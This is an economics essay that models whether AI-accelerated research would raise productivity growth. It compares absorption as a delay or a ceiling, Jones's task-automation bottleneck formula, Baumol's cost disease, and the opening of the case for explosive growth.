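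Other possible causes have little to do with knowledge. EIG points to slower growth in the labour supply, which reduces the number of new firms, and to established companies that use political influence against competitors. It also cites research finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in business dynamism. Some of the missing growth may have gone unmeasured, because Fort and colleagues count only the sales of firms' US establishments, while many American firms now design their products at home and have them made abroad.

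A collapse in invention is an unlikely cause of the slowdown since the early 2000s, because patents predicted growth so steadily. Poor adoption probably doesn't explain the whole growth record since the 1970s either, since sustaining Moore's Law took much more research over time.

### If AI multiplied research effort by ten

If ideas are the scarce input, ten times the research effort brings ten times the productivity growth at first. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research becomes about 3.4% less productive each time the whole economy's productivity rises by 1%. If productivity had been growing at 1.5% a year, growth would jump to 15%, then fall to about 5% after five years and just over 3% after ten. Growth would eventually return to its old rate, leaving productivity about twice as high as it would otherwise have been. The calculation assumes a single tenfold jump on top of the usual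 increase in research, and that every idea comes into use immediately.

The estimates of Fort and colleagues imply a smaller gain from firms' own patents. If 10% more R&D brings 4.6% more patents, ten times the R&D brings about three times as many. Patents predicted two percentage points of sales growth in 2012–17, so tripling the growth of patent stocks would add about four points over five years, or 0.8 of a point a year. The gain would shrink as the stocks grew. This calculation applies estimates based on ordinary changes in R&D budgets far outside their range, and it leaves out what other firms gain from the patents. On these numbers, a boom would have to come mostly from ideas spreading beyond the firms that invented them, even though ideas are no harder to find.

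EIG concludes that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom, because other drags on growth would remain. Whether that is right depends on how those drags work. A slowly growing workforce might reduce growth by the same amount however many ideas arrive, so extra ideas would still add their full value. Weak diffusion would cancel the gain only if it limited how many ideas could be put to use each year, rather than keeping a constant share of them out of use. The historical data can't show which of these cases holds, because R&D in the Census panel only tripled over four decades.

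A tenfold increase in research over a few years would be a much better test of whether growth has lacked ideas or their use. If the problem is that ideas spread poorly between firms, patents and breakthroughs should multiply while leading firms pull further ahead and the typical firm barely improves. If the problem is a shortage of ideas, ordinary firms should start improving faster soon after the leaders do, and the same research effort should then bring smaller improvements each year.

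## Modelling absorption as a delay or as a ceiling

Economists have two standard equations for how new technology comes into use. They differ by a single factor and give nearly the same results at today's pace of research. If research became ten times faster, the technology that firms use would eventually improve ten times faster under one equation, but could never improve faster than a fixed rate under the other. The choice of equation therefore determines much of the result of any forecast built on it.

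In both equations, T is frontier technology, which grows at rate g, and A is technology in use. The absorption rate, Φ, measures how quickly firms adopt unused technology.

### Absorption as a delay

The first equation comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Their evidence was that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier. They thought these farmers could better judge what they read in farm journals or heard from seed companies. A farmer with less schooling was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had tried a technique successfully. Nelson and Phelps define T as the technology firms would use if new methods spread instantly. It includes findings that nobody has used yet, unlike the frontier in studies that compare countries.

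They assume that firms put a constant share of the unused technology into use each year:

dA/dt = Φ(T − A)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology in use, Φ(T/A − 1). As in Aghion and Jaravel's equation for countries, the gap adjusts until both grow at the same rate:

Φ(T/A − 1) = g, so A/T = Φ/(Φ + g)

Suppose Φ is 10%. The estimates of Griffith and colleagues imply roughly this rate for an industry that spends 3% of its value added on R&D, although they measured the gap in logarithms and between countries. If the frontier grows at 2% a year, firms settle at 0.10/0.12, or 83%, of frontier technology. If it grows at 20%, they settle at 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Firms then use a much smaller part of what researchers know, but their technology still ends up growing at 20% a year, so slow absorption lowers the level of their technology without capping its growth.

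The model resembles the earlier example of a firm that can take in any number of findings but needs ten years for each, except that the wait varies. If firms adopt a tenth of the unused technology each year, the average wait is ten years, but some findings come into use almost at once.

Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model in which firms adopt every technique after the same delay. With a ten-year delay, firms would use 82% of frontier technology when g is 2% but only 14% when it is 20%, because they would not yet have adopted anything from the last decade of fast research. Growth would again reach 20%. Nelson and Phelps found the fixed delay unreasonable because firms should adopt techniques sooner when the unused ones become more profitable.

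### Absorption as a ceiling

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this equation with a logistic one, which they used to study how countries catch up. Without their term for a country's own innovation, it is:

dA/dt = ΦA(1 − A/T)

This is the Nelson–Phelps equation multiplied by A/T. The extra factor slows absorption when firms are far behind. The growth rate of A is Φ(1 − A/T), which cannot exceed Φ, however large T becomes.

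With Φ at 10% and g at 2%, firms settle at 80% of frontier technology, against 83% in the first model. When research is slow, the models are hard to tell apart from the overall gap alone. With g at 20%, the second model has no stable gap. Growth in the technology in use approaches 10% while the frontier keeps growing at 20%, so A/T falls towards zero.

The table shows the years after a sudden jump in g from 2% to 20%, starting from each model's stable gap.

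| Years after the jump | Delay: growth of A | Delay: A/T | Ceiling: growth of A | Ceiling: A/T |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0% | 83% | 2.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 44% | 6.3% | 37% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 36% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 20 | 19.9% | 33% | 9.4% | 6% |

Growth speeds up at first in both models, so a few years of accelerating productivity would be poor evidence against a ceiling, and a widening gap would be poor evidence for one. By the tenth year the models differ clearly, because the gap has almost stopped widening in the first but not in the second.

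Even with the ceiling, growth in technology in use rises almost fivefold, because firms start well below their maximum rate. If Φ were only 3%, growth could rise from 2% to 3% at most, but firms would already be using just a third of frontier technology. A very low ceiling should therefore leave a large stock of useful but unused technology even before research speeds up.

Benhabib and Spiegel's test of the two forms weakly favours the ceiling. They used data on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and a combined equation with a parameter, s, that equals −1 for the delay and 1 for the ceiling. In their main version, they estimated s at 2.3, which was significantly above zero at the 10% level and not significantly different from 1. When they measured each country's schooling as an average over the period instead of at the start, the estimate was close to 1 but no longer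 significantly different from zero.

Under the logistic form, a country that absorbs too slowly falls behind for good. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling among adults over 25 to match American productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threshold was estimated from the same 35 years of data and countries with little schooling often had other problems. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the updated threshold of 1.95 years.

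In the simplified equation, a follower keeps up only if its Φ exceeds g, the frontier's growth rate. A country with a Φ of 10% keeps up when the frontier grows at 2%, but not when it grows at 20%. At the higher rate, rich countries could fall behind the frontier just as poorly schooled countries fell behind the United States. The country data can't confirm this because the American frontier never grew nearly that fast.

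### The people who do the absorbing

In the Nelson–Phelps equation, the amount firms absorb each year depends only on Φ and the size of the gap. If the gap is ten times larger, the same managers and engineers put ten times as much new technology into use. That could be realistic if most of the work is waiting, as with long battery tests that a laboratory can run side by side, but it is harder to believe if every finding needs an engineer's attention.

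In the logistic equation, when firms are far behind the frontier, the amount of technology they absorb each year approaches ΦA, so it depends on the technology they already use, A, rather than on the size of the frontier. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that distant technologies are harder to adopt, partly because a method developed for one mix of labour and capital may not suit another.

A similar limit appears in the economist Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Mahoney (2009) summarises her argument in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*. New managers have no experience of working together inside the firm, so existing managers have to introduce and instruct them, which limits how many the firm can take on at once. If the firm expands faster than its people gain this experience, it becomes less efficient. Once managers have carried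 out one expansion, they have time to plan the next, so the limit applies to the firm's rate of growth, not its eventual size.

If ten experienced managers can together train one newcomer a year, the team can grow by at most 10% a year, however many people apply. If each manager can oversee a fixed amount of new technology, the firm's ability to absorb technology can't grow faster than 10% a year either. Penrose was explaining how firms expand, so applying her argument to technology is an analogy, but it gives a concrete reason why the amount a firm absorbs would depend on what it already has.

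*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* tested the limit on Japanese companies that had entered American industries. In industries with high globalisation, unionisation and tacit knowledge (knowledge that is hard to write down), rapid expansion in one period reduced growth in the next, which fits Penrose's account. However, this finding concerns particular kinds of industry. An economy also has more options than a single firm, because it can grow through new firms or by moving workers to firms that absorb well, although new firms need experienced people too.

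In a footnote, Benhabib and Spiegel mention a different reading of the logistic equation, which comes from epidemiology. Firms adopt a technology after contact with others that have it, so adoption is slow when there are few adopters, fastest when about half the firms have adopted, and slow again near the end. Many economists think of diffusion as this S-shaped curve. But if a thousand technologies each followed such a curve at the same time, they would take no longer to spread than one. The economy would then have a delay but no ceiling. A ceiling arises only if technologies compete for the same limited attention, or if firms must master earlier technologies before they can adopt later ones. The S-curve of a single product can't show whether either condition holds.

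Both equations also treat the growth of frontier technology as independent of how much of it firms use, which Nelson and Phelps acknowledge is a simplification. Laboratories need manufactured instruments and computers, so slow absorption could eventually slow research as well. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) simulates interconnected technologies, where a stalled technology can start growing again when others advance. Fast growth with slow diffusion made the whole group stagnate sooner and at a lower level than slow growth with fast diffusion. This is only one simulation, but it shows how a delay could do more harm when technologies depend on each other.

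### If AI raises the absorption rate

So far Φ has stayed at 10% while research became ten times faster. AI might also help firms notice, check and deploy findings, which would raise Φ. Whether it can is an empirical question, but the table shows where each model would end up if Φ rose and frontier growth stayed at 20%.

| Absorption rate Φ | Delay: growth of A | Delay: A/T | Ceiling: growth of A | Ceiling: A/T |
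|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 20% | 33% | 10% | falls towards 0 |
| 15% | 20% | 43% | 15% | falls towards 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 20% | 60% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% | 20% | 80% |

With a delay, faster absorption raises the level of technology in use but has no lasting effect on its growth. Raising Φ from 10% to 50% a year gives firms about 2.1 times the technology they would otherwise have, equivalent to a little under four years of growth at 20%. Returning to the original 83% requires a tenfold rise in Φ, the same as the rise in g.

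With a ceiling, each extra percentage point of Φ adds a percentage point to long-run growth until Φ reaches g, so it matters a great deal whether AI can check results or refit factories. Once Φ is above g, the economy behaves much as it does with a delay, and further improvements only narrow the gap between the frontier and technology in use. But if frontier growth keeps rising, it will eventually exceed any fixed Φ. Growth in technology in use would then stay at Φ in the ceiling model but keep rising in the delay model.

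Cohen and Levinthal's model implies that firms invest more in absorption when there is more to learn, and the Nelson–Phelps model shows how much the benefit of doing so increases. Raising Φ by 1% raises technology in use by g/(Φ + g) percent in the long run. If Φ is 10%, that is 0.17% when the frontier grows at 2% and 0.67% when it grows at 20%, four times as much. Nelson and Phelps likewise concluded that the return to education is higher when technology advances faster. Holding Φ constant after a tenfold acceleration is therefore likely to be too pessimistic. How far Φ could rise is much less clear, particularly if the limit is the time people need to gain experience.

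### More candidate ideas than resources to process them

A shortage of processing capacity can also affect the frontier itself. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, just as an agricultural station crosses plant varieties. His main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate potential ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable.

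The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains the model with a numerical example. An economy that begins with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of these turn out to be useful, it gains 49 ideas, and its 149 ideas can form 6,076 untried pairs. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but there are 1.6 million new pairs to test in round five and 153 million in round six. If each test costs $1 million, all of America's 2020 output, $21 trillion, would pay for only 21 million tests, so from round six on, a larger supply of untested pairs makes no difference.

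Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, give the equation behind this result. With H candidate ideas and a research budget R, shared equally among them, it is:

useful new ideas per year = H × π(R/H)

Here π is the probability that a candidate succeeds, which rises with the money spent on it. When there are very many candidates, each gets very little money, and π becomes proportional to that amount, so H cancels out. Suppose $1,000 spent on a candidate buys a 1% chance of success and $100 buys 0.1%. A budget of $1 million then yields ten successes whether it covers 1,000 candidates or 10,000.

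Growth continues in this model because successful ideas raise output, which funds more research. It settles at a constant rate that depends on how effectively research spending turns candidate ideas into usable knowledge. If AI only proposed more candidates, that rate would not change.

If AI made processing more productive, it would raise the growth rate permanently, unlike a higher Φ in the delay model. In Tsur and Zemel's version, in which the economy chooses how much to spend on research, the interest rate rises in proportion to processing productivity raised to the power of labour's share of income. If that share is two thirds, the interest rate starts at 5% and growth starts at 2%, then under the simplest version of their preferences, making processing ten times as productive raises the interest rate to about 23% and growth to about 20%. Under the same assumptions, the economy spends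 27% of its income on research before the change and 58% after it, so these figures are a much better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The constant growth rate also depends on processing costs. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds costs of generating and validating knowledge that rise as ideas multiply. Depending on how fast the costs rise, knowledge may stagnate or shrink, or its growth may accelerate without bound.

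Processing in Weitzman's sense overlaps only partly with absorption. It covers the development and testing that show whether an idea works, but not the staff training and plant refitting that a firm would still have to do. Too little testing could slow T at the same time as too few experienced managers slow A.

### Choosing among more findings

None of these models includes much benefit from choosing well among findings. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected to counting combinations of ideas because most of them, like chicken ice cream, are not worth having. If a firm can absorb findings only at a fixed rate, how much it gains from a larger supply depends on how widely the findings differ in value.

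Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each combination as a recipe with a randomly drawn productivity, and assumes that the economy uses the best recipe it has evaluated. After K independent draws, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is about 1/K. The best draw therefore tends to be near the productivity level that a single draw has a 1/K chance of exceeding. That level depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good recipes become rare.

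With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−θx), and setting this equal to 1/K puts the best of K draws near (ln K)/θ. Ten times as many draws raise the best one by (ln 10)/θ, or about 2.3 times the value of an average draw. The gain is the same whether the number of draws goes from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β), and the best draw grows in proportion to K^(1/β). If β is 2, each tenfold increase in the number of draws multiplies the best one by √10, or about 3.2.

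The same reasoning applies to the battery firm that can absorb 60 findings a year. If it can rank all findings perfectly and their values follow an exponential distribution, the best 60 of 100 are worth 1.5 units each on average, and the best 60 of 1,000 are worth 3.8. The firm gets about 2.5 times as much value from the same number of findings. If the values instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, it gets about 3.2 times as much. Both gains are large, but well short of the tenfold increase in available findings.

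If the supply of findings then keeps growing by 20% a year, the firm's average pick gains 0.2 units a year under the exponential distribution, which is about 5% growth at first and a smaller percentage each year after. Under the Pareto distribution, the average pick becomes 10% more valuable every year. Growth can therefore continue even when there is a ceiling on the number of findings that firms can absorb.

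The shape of the tail matters here, and Charles Jones offers some evidence on it. In Samuel Kortum's earlier model, which has a Pareto tail, steady growth needs only a constant yearly flow of valuable new ideas, because later ideas bring the same percentage improvements as earlier ones. With a thinner tail, the flow has to keep rising. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which Jones takes as support for thinner tails. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, but this suggests that the smaller gains are more likely. They could be smaller still if the distribution is normal, since the best of 100 draws then averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 averages only 3.2.

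All of these gains require screening to use few resources. A draw in Jones's model is a recipe that somebody has already evaluated, while *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that Weitzman's researchers have to spend resources on every combination they explore. Suppose that screening one finding uses 1% of the capacity needed to absorb it. Screening all 1,000 would take up 10 of the battery firm's 60 places. If the findings' values follow an exponential distribution, the best 50 would still be worth a little over twice what the firm got from 100 findings. If screening used 5%, it would take up 50 places, and the ten findings the firm could still absorb would be worth less in total than the 60 it used before. The firm would do better to screen only some of the 1,000.

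AI could be useful for this step even if it did nothing to speed up the later ones. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models AI as a way of predicting which combinations are worth trying. One of its examples is Atomwise, a company that uses AI to identify promising drug compounds. Imperfect predictions can still help. If the values of findings are normally distributed and a screen's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with them, findings chosen by score will on average exceed the mean value by half as much as findings chosen by a perfect ranking.

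Screening may still depend on people who know the field. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research on drug development which found that AI helped most at firms with enough expertise to filter out false positives. This finding is close to Cohen and Levinthal's point about prior knowledge.

The calculations also assume that the extra findings are as good as the old ones. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, firms choose how ambitious their research should be. Automating research tasks can at first lead them to attempt more radical innovations. But beyond some level of automation, competitors replace each new product so quickly that firms may switch to safer, incremental work. A firm choosing among 1,000 findings instead of 100 could then have less than ten times as many outstanding ones to pick from.

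## Calculating the gain when only some tasks are automated

AI may speed up some research tasks enormously and leave others as slow as before. The absorption models take the resulting pace of research as given, while Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper on AI in research and development shows how to calculate it. His method gives the number of times faster progress becomes on the same research budget. It works for any list of tasks, including absorption as well as discovery.

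### Averaging the tasks

Jones's production function is:

Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ), with θ below 0

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the life of a battery, and Ż is how much it improves per year. Each task has its own output, r. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises.

The bracket is an average whose type depends on θ. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so a high output on one task can make up for a low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which is the reciprocal of the average of the outputs' reciprocals. If a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI becomes infinitely productive at one of them, the reciprocals become 1 and 0. Their average is one half, so the project's output rises from 1 to 2. The San Francisco Fed's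 *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), the transcript of a talk Jones gave that April, uses this example to explain why infinite ability at half the tasks of cancer research would only double its pace.

Applying the model to a particular field requires the automation share, a measure of how good the machines are at their tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In the model, people can do every task, and a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if it gets more for its money by doing so.

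The measure of how good a machine is therefore includes its cost. For a type of maths problem, Jones would divide the machine's correct solutions per hour by its hourly cost and compare the result with the same figure for people. An AI system that is as good as a mathematician but costs a hundredth as much has a hundredfold advantage. Jones combines these advantages across tasks into a single index, using another average that gives most weight to the smallest. With θ at −1, the index rises only fourfold if machines become infinitely good at half of their tasks.

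The strength of the bottlenecks is θ itself, and lower values mean stronger bottlenecks.

Jones thinks benchmarks could supply much of the data. PaperBench, for example, tests whether AI systems can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system Jones cites managed 21% of them in 2025, which gives a first estimate of the automation share for that kind of work. Ordinary benchmark scores are less useful because they are arithmetic averages, and a 2% error rate that would be very good on an exam could ruin a rocket.

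### Better machines at today's tasks

About two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to labour, so Jones's main examples assign the remaining third to machines. Suppose a battery laboratory spends $2 million a year on people and $1 million on machines, and θ is −1. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

The gain of 2.25 is the product of two factors of 1.5. First, the machine tasks used to account for a third of what slowed the project, and removing that third makes the project 1.5 times as fast. Second, those tasks now cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend all $3 million on people and do 1.5 times as much of every human task.

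The first part is Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much a program speeds up when only some of it runs faster. If a third of the running time disappears, the program runs 1.5 times as fast. Jones points out that the law is a weighted harmonic average, so it matches a θ of −1. A laboratory gains more than the program only because it can move money to the slow tasks.

Most of this gain comes well before machines become infinitely good. Machines ten times as good would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as good would make it 2.0 times as fast. A small improvement in machines raises the rate of progress by the size of the improvement times the machines' share of spending, so a 1% improvement here raises it by about 0.33%.

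Even a third is too large a share for AI, because much of this spending pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, infinitely good AI removes a sixth of the drag and frees a sixth of the budget, making progress 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as fast. That would raise annual TFP growth from 1.8% to 2.6%. This is far from explosive growth, but after 150 years living standards would be about 50 times as high as today, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

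### Taking over human tasks

Suppose instead that machines take over every human task, but are no better at the new tasks than at their present ones. If they now do half of all tasks for a third of the money, they must deliver about four times as much per dollar as people. Full automation then makes progress 2.25 times as fast, which matches the earlier figure by coincidence. If the machines were barely cheaper than people, full automation would add almost nothing.

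Large gains need broader automation and better machines together. Let m be the multiple by which machines improve and h the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With s for the machines' initial share of spending and a for the initial automation share, Jones's formula becomes:

speed-up = [m^(−b) × s × (1 − h(1 − a))/a + h(1 − s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ at −1, s at one third and a at one half, this simplifies to:

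speed-up = 1 ÷ [(2 − h)/(3√m) + 2h/3]²

The first term in the bracket is the drag from machine tasks, which shrinks as machines improve. The second is the drag from human tasks, which shrinks only if people do fewer of them. The table applies the formula.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as now | 10 times as good | 100 times as good | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
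| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | none |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. On these assumptions, machines must take over slightly more than half of today's human tasks to make that speedup possible, however intelligent they are. He applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" described by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Millions of synthetic geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside a computer.

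Jones concludes that the share of tasks automated matters more than brilliance at a narrow set of tasks. The upper rows of the table support this more strongly than the lower ones. Once AI has automated 80% of human tasks and is ten times as good as today's machines, another tenfold improvement raises the speed-up from 9.6 to 27, while automating half of the remaining human tasks raises it only to 14. This is because the machine tasks then limit the speed-up more than the remaining human tasks do.

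All these multiples describe the initial jump. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, as Bloom and colleagues found, the growth rate falls back afterwards. The formula also assumes that machines are as good, on average, at newly automated tasks as at old ones. Laboratories would probably automate the easiest tasks first, so automating the last ones could bring a smaller gain than the table implies.

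The human share may also change after the initial automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with complementary tasks, where each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. If that percentage were 1, doubling the level of technology would halve the human share and, with θ at −1, quadruple the upper limit on progress. But new tools can also create new tasks for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations and people still do a large share of the important work.

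### Counting absorption among the tasks

Jones does not treat absorption separately, but his formula can cover it if Z is an outcome that includes use. For the battery coating, Z would be the productivity of battery factories, and the tasks would run from forming a hypothesis to training the operators of the production line. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the tasks that people now do, and the remaining 20% are all absorption tasks, such as running the pilot plant and agreeing changes with the carmaker.

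The upper limit is then about 56 times today's rate of progress. If machines improve only tenfold, the speed-up is about 9.6 times. This gap is a reason to be careful with forecasts that assume superintelligence. An absorption bottleneck of this size would in principle allow explosive growth, though a tenfold improvement in machines would not quite produce it.

In this example, absorption tasks start at 13% of total spending and rise to 41% after a tenfold improvement in machines, so the budget pays for about three times as much absorption work as before. At the upper limit, the whole budget goes to absorption and pays for 7.5 times the original amount. Huiyu Li, who interviewed Jones in the San Francisco Fed talk, described being a bottleneck as a form of job security, and Jones agreed that payments go to whatever remains hard.

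But a firm may not be able to buy that much absorption quickly. In Penrose's account, experienced managers can train only so many newcomers a year. If the amount of human absorption work stays fixed and the rest of the budget goes to machines, the speed-up from a tenfold improvement falls from 9.6 to 5.7, and the upper limit falls from 56 to 7.5. Most of the very large gain came from assuming that the firm could quickly hire enough experienced people.

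Wages could cause a similar problem. Jones holds them constant because research is only about 3% of the economy, so laboratories can hire more staff without affecting pay much. This assumption is less convincing for absorption, which needs plant engineers and managers from every industry. If many firms tried to expand absorption at once, wages would rise and the same budget would hire fewer people.

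Even 5.7 may be too high. When absorption work can't expand, further progress has to come from findings that are more valuable or easier to use. When the battery firm that could absorb 60 findings a year had ten times as many to choose from, it gained only about 2.5 to 3.2 times as much value, even with a perfect ranking. The comparison is rough because the two calculations define research output differently, but it suggests that θ could be well below −1 at this step.

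The formula does not account for waiting time. It weights each task by its cost, so a battery test that occupies a cheap test station for six months hardly counts, even if everyone else has to wait for the result. The formula is better suited to limits on throughput than to delays.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's choice of −1 is based mainly on his work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), they used a production function like the one above to analyse hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately, looking at how a project's output changed with the people on it. According to Jones, the estimate of θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

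That evidence is impressively broad, but it concerns people rather than machines. A weak collaborator may hold back a strong one for reasons that have little to do with whether fast simulation can make up for slow experiments. People also vary much less than machines might. An estimate based on ordinary differences between researchers is a poor guide to what happens when one task becomes a thousand times cheaper, because a laboratory might then redesign the whole project around that task.

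The choice of θ matters far more for superintelligence than for moderate improvements. The table below keeps the other assumptions of the absorption example, in which AI takes over 80% of human tasks and the budget is free to move.

| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with machines 10 times as good | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 14 | 422 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 56 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 7.4 | 21 |

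A forecaster who is unsure about θ can still make a useful estimate of the gain from machines that are ten times as good, because the answers differ by a factor of two, compared with a factor of twenty for infinitely good machines.

Jones also offers some informal tests. One is whether a single mistake can ruin the whole project, as a missing engine ruins a rocket. If so, θ is zero or lower. Another is whether progress sped up dramatically when some important task became vastly easier. Running one large regression by hand would take a lifetime, and statistical software does it in seconds, but economics does not advance millions of times faster as a result. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem in biology, but drug developers still have to do the experiments that follow.

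He makes the same argument about the whole economy. Over about five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys rose by a factor of around 10^17, while total factor productivity roughly tripled. Charles Jones similarly points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

These comparisons rule out the ordinary average, but they alone don't show that θ is as low as −1. With a θ of zero, the geometric average, a task that makes up 3% of the total and improves 10^17-fold would raise output about threefold. The record could therefore reflect moderate bottlenecks and a small share of tasks, or stronger bottlenecks and a larger share. Changes in spending favour the second explanation. As a task becomes cheaper, its share of spending stays constant if θ is zero but shrinks if θ is below zero, as farming's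 did when combine harvesters replaced hand labour.

Direct estimates for machines are scarce and can depend heavily on the method. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily computing power and human thinking replace each other in AI research. Its baseline model finds that they are strong substitutes. A second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, finds an elasticity of substitution close to zero. In that case, a laboratory that automated all its researchers would still need much more computing power to go much faster.

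This casts some doubt on the idea that fields done entirely on computers will escape bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones expects AI to have its largest effects in those fields because they require no laboratory work. That is plausible for pure mathematics, but AI research still needs experiments, even if they run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, human labour and data among the things that could hold AI research back.

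### Bottlenecks between fields

Even if AI makes progress ten times as fast in some fields, the economy still has to combine those fields' products with products from fields where little has changed. This second round of averaging can remove much of the gain. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

The mechanism is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall. If people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, they spend a smaller share of their income on its products. A larger share then goes to industries that have hardly improved, such as restaurants, where a meal still needs a cook and a waiter. Total productivity growth is an average across industries weighted by spending, so the slow industries count for more each year.

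In a simple example, two sectors start with equal shares of spending. Productivity grows at 2% a year in one and 20% in the other, roughly what a speed-up of 9.6 would give an industry that used to grow at 2%. Overall growth is initially the average, 11%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two products is one half, spending then shifts as follows.

| Years | Fast sector's share of spending | Overall growth |
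|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 16% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 4% | 2.7% |

Growth falls back towards 2% even though the fast sector never slows. People are still much better off for the boom. After 20 years, productivity is about 2.8 times what it would have been if both sectors had grown at 2%, and the ratio eventually approaches four. It stops there because the fast sector's products become practically free and people spend nearly everything on the slow sector.

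The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between products being below 1. If it were above 1, customers would move their spending towards the fast sector, and overall growth would rise towards 20%. The shrinking shares of agriculture and manufacturing in rich economies suggest that the elasticity is below 1 for broad sectors, though not necessarily for close alternatives, such as two kinds of battery.

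Absorption can affect this calculation in two ways. It may be one of the slow tasks within a field, and firms in some fields may absorb new findings more easily than firms in others. A software company that improves its own code in a week could be in the fast sector while hospitals and builders remain in the slow one. Someone who looked only at the fast sector would then overestimate how much the economy had changed.

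The gain also depends on which industries AI improves. In the two-sector example, raising the fast sector's growth from 20% to 40% would leave long-run growth at 2%, while raising the slow sector's from 2% to 4% would double it. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones says that AI might suit services better than earlier machines did, because much service work is cognitive, such as diagnosis and drafting contracts.

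## Testing the argument for explosive growth

According to the argument for explosive growth, the slow sectors will not stay slow. AI systems add to the supply of researchers, and their research improves AI and raises output in other industries. Higher output pays for more computing power, which runs more AI researchers. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but growth keeps speeding up if every round of this loop adds more research capacity than the extra difficulty uses up.

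At present the loop breaks because a richer economy can use its savings to buy more factories and computers, but the number of researchers depends on population and schooling. If AI could do everything that people do, savings would buy workers and researchers too. Twice as many machines would then produce twice the output with existing methods, and the extra research would improve those methods. Trammell and Korinek (2020), Davidson (2021), and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) began the current debate by arguing that this kind of automation could make growth explosive. Sceptics build on a slightly older model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In that model, growth can explode if AI takes over the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that are hard to automate may hold it back.

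Growth forecasts differ widely. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Dario Amodei's suggestion of 10–15% a year and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that allows for 30% or more. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

### Whether software can improve itself fast enough

The feedback loop is shortest in AI software, because a more efficient program lets the same computers do more research. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when the returns to research effort (r, or λ/β) are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1.

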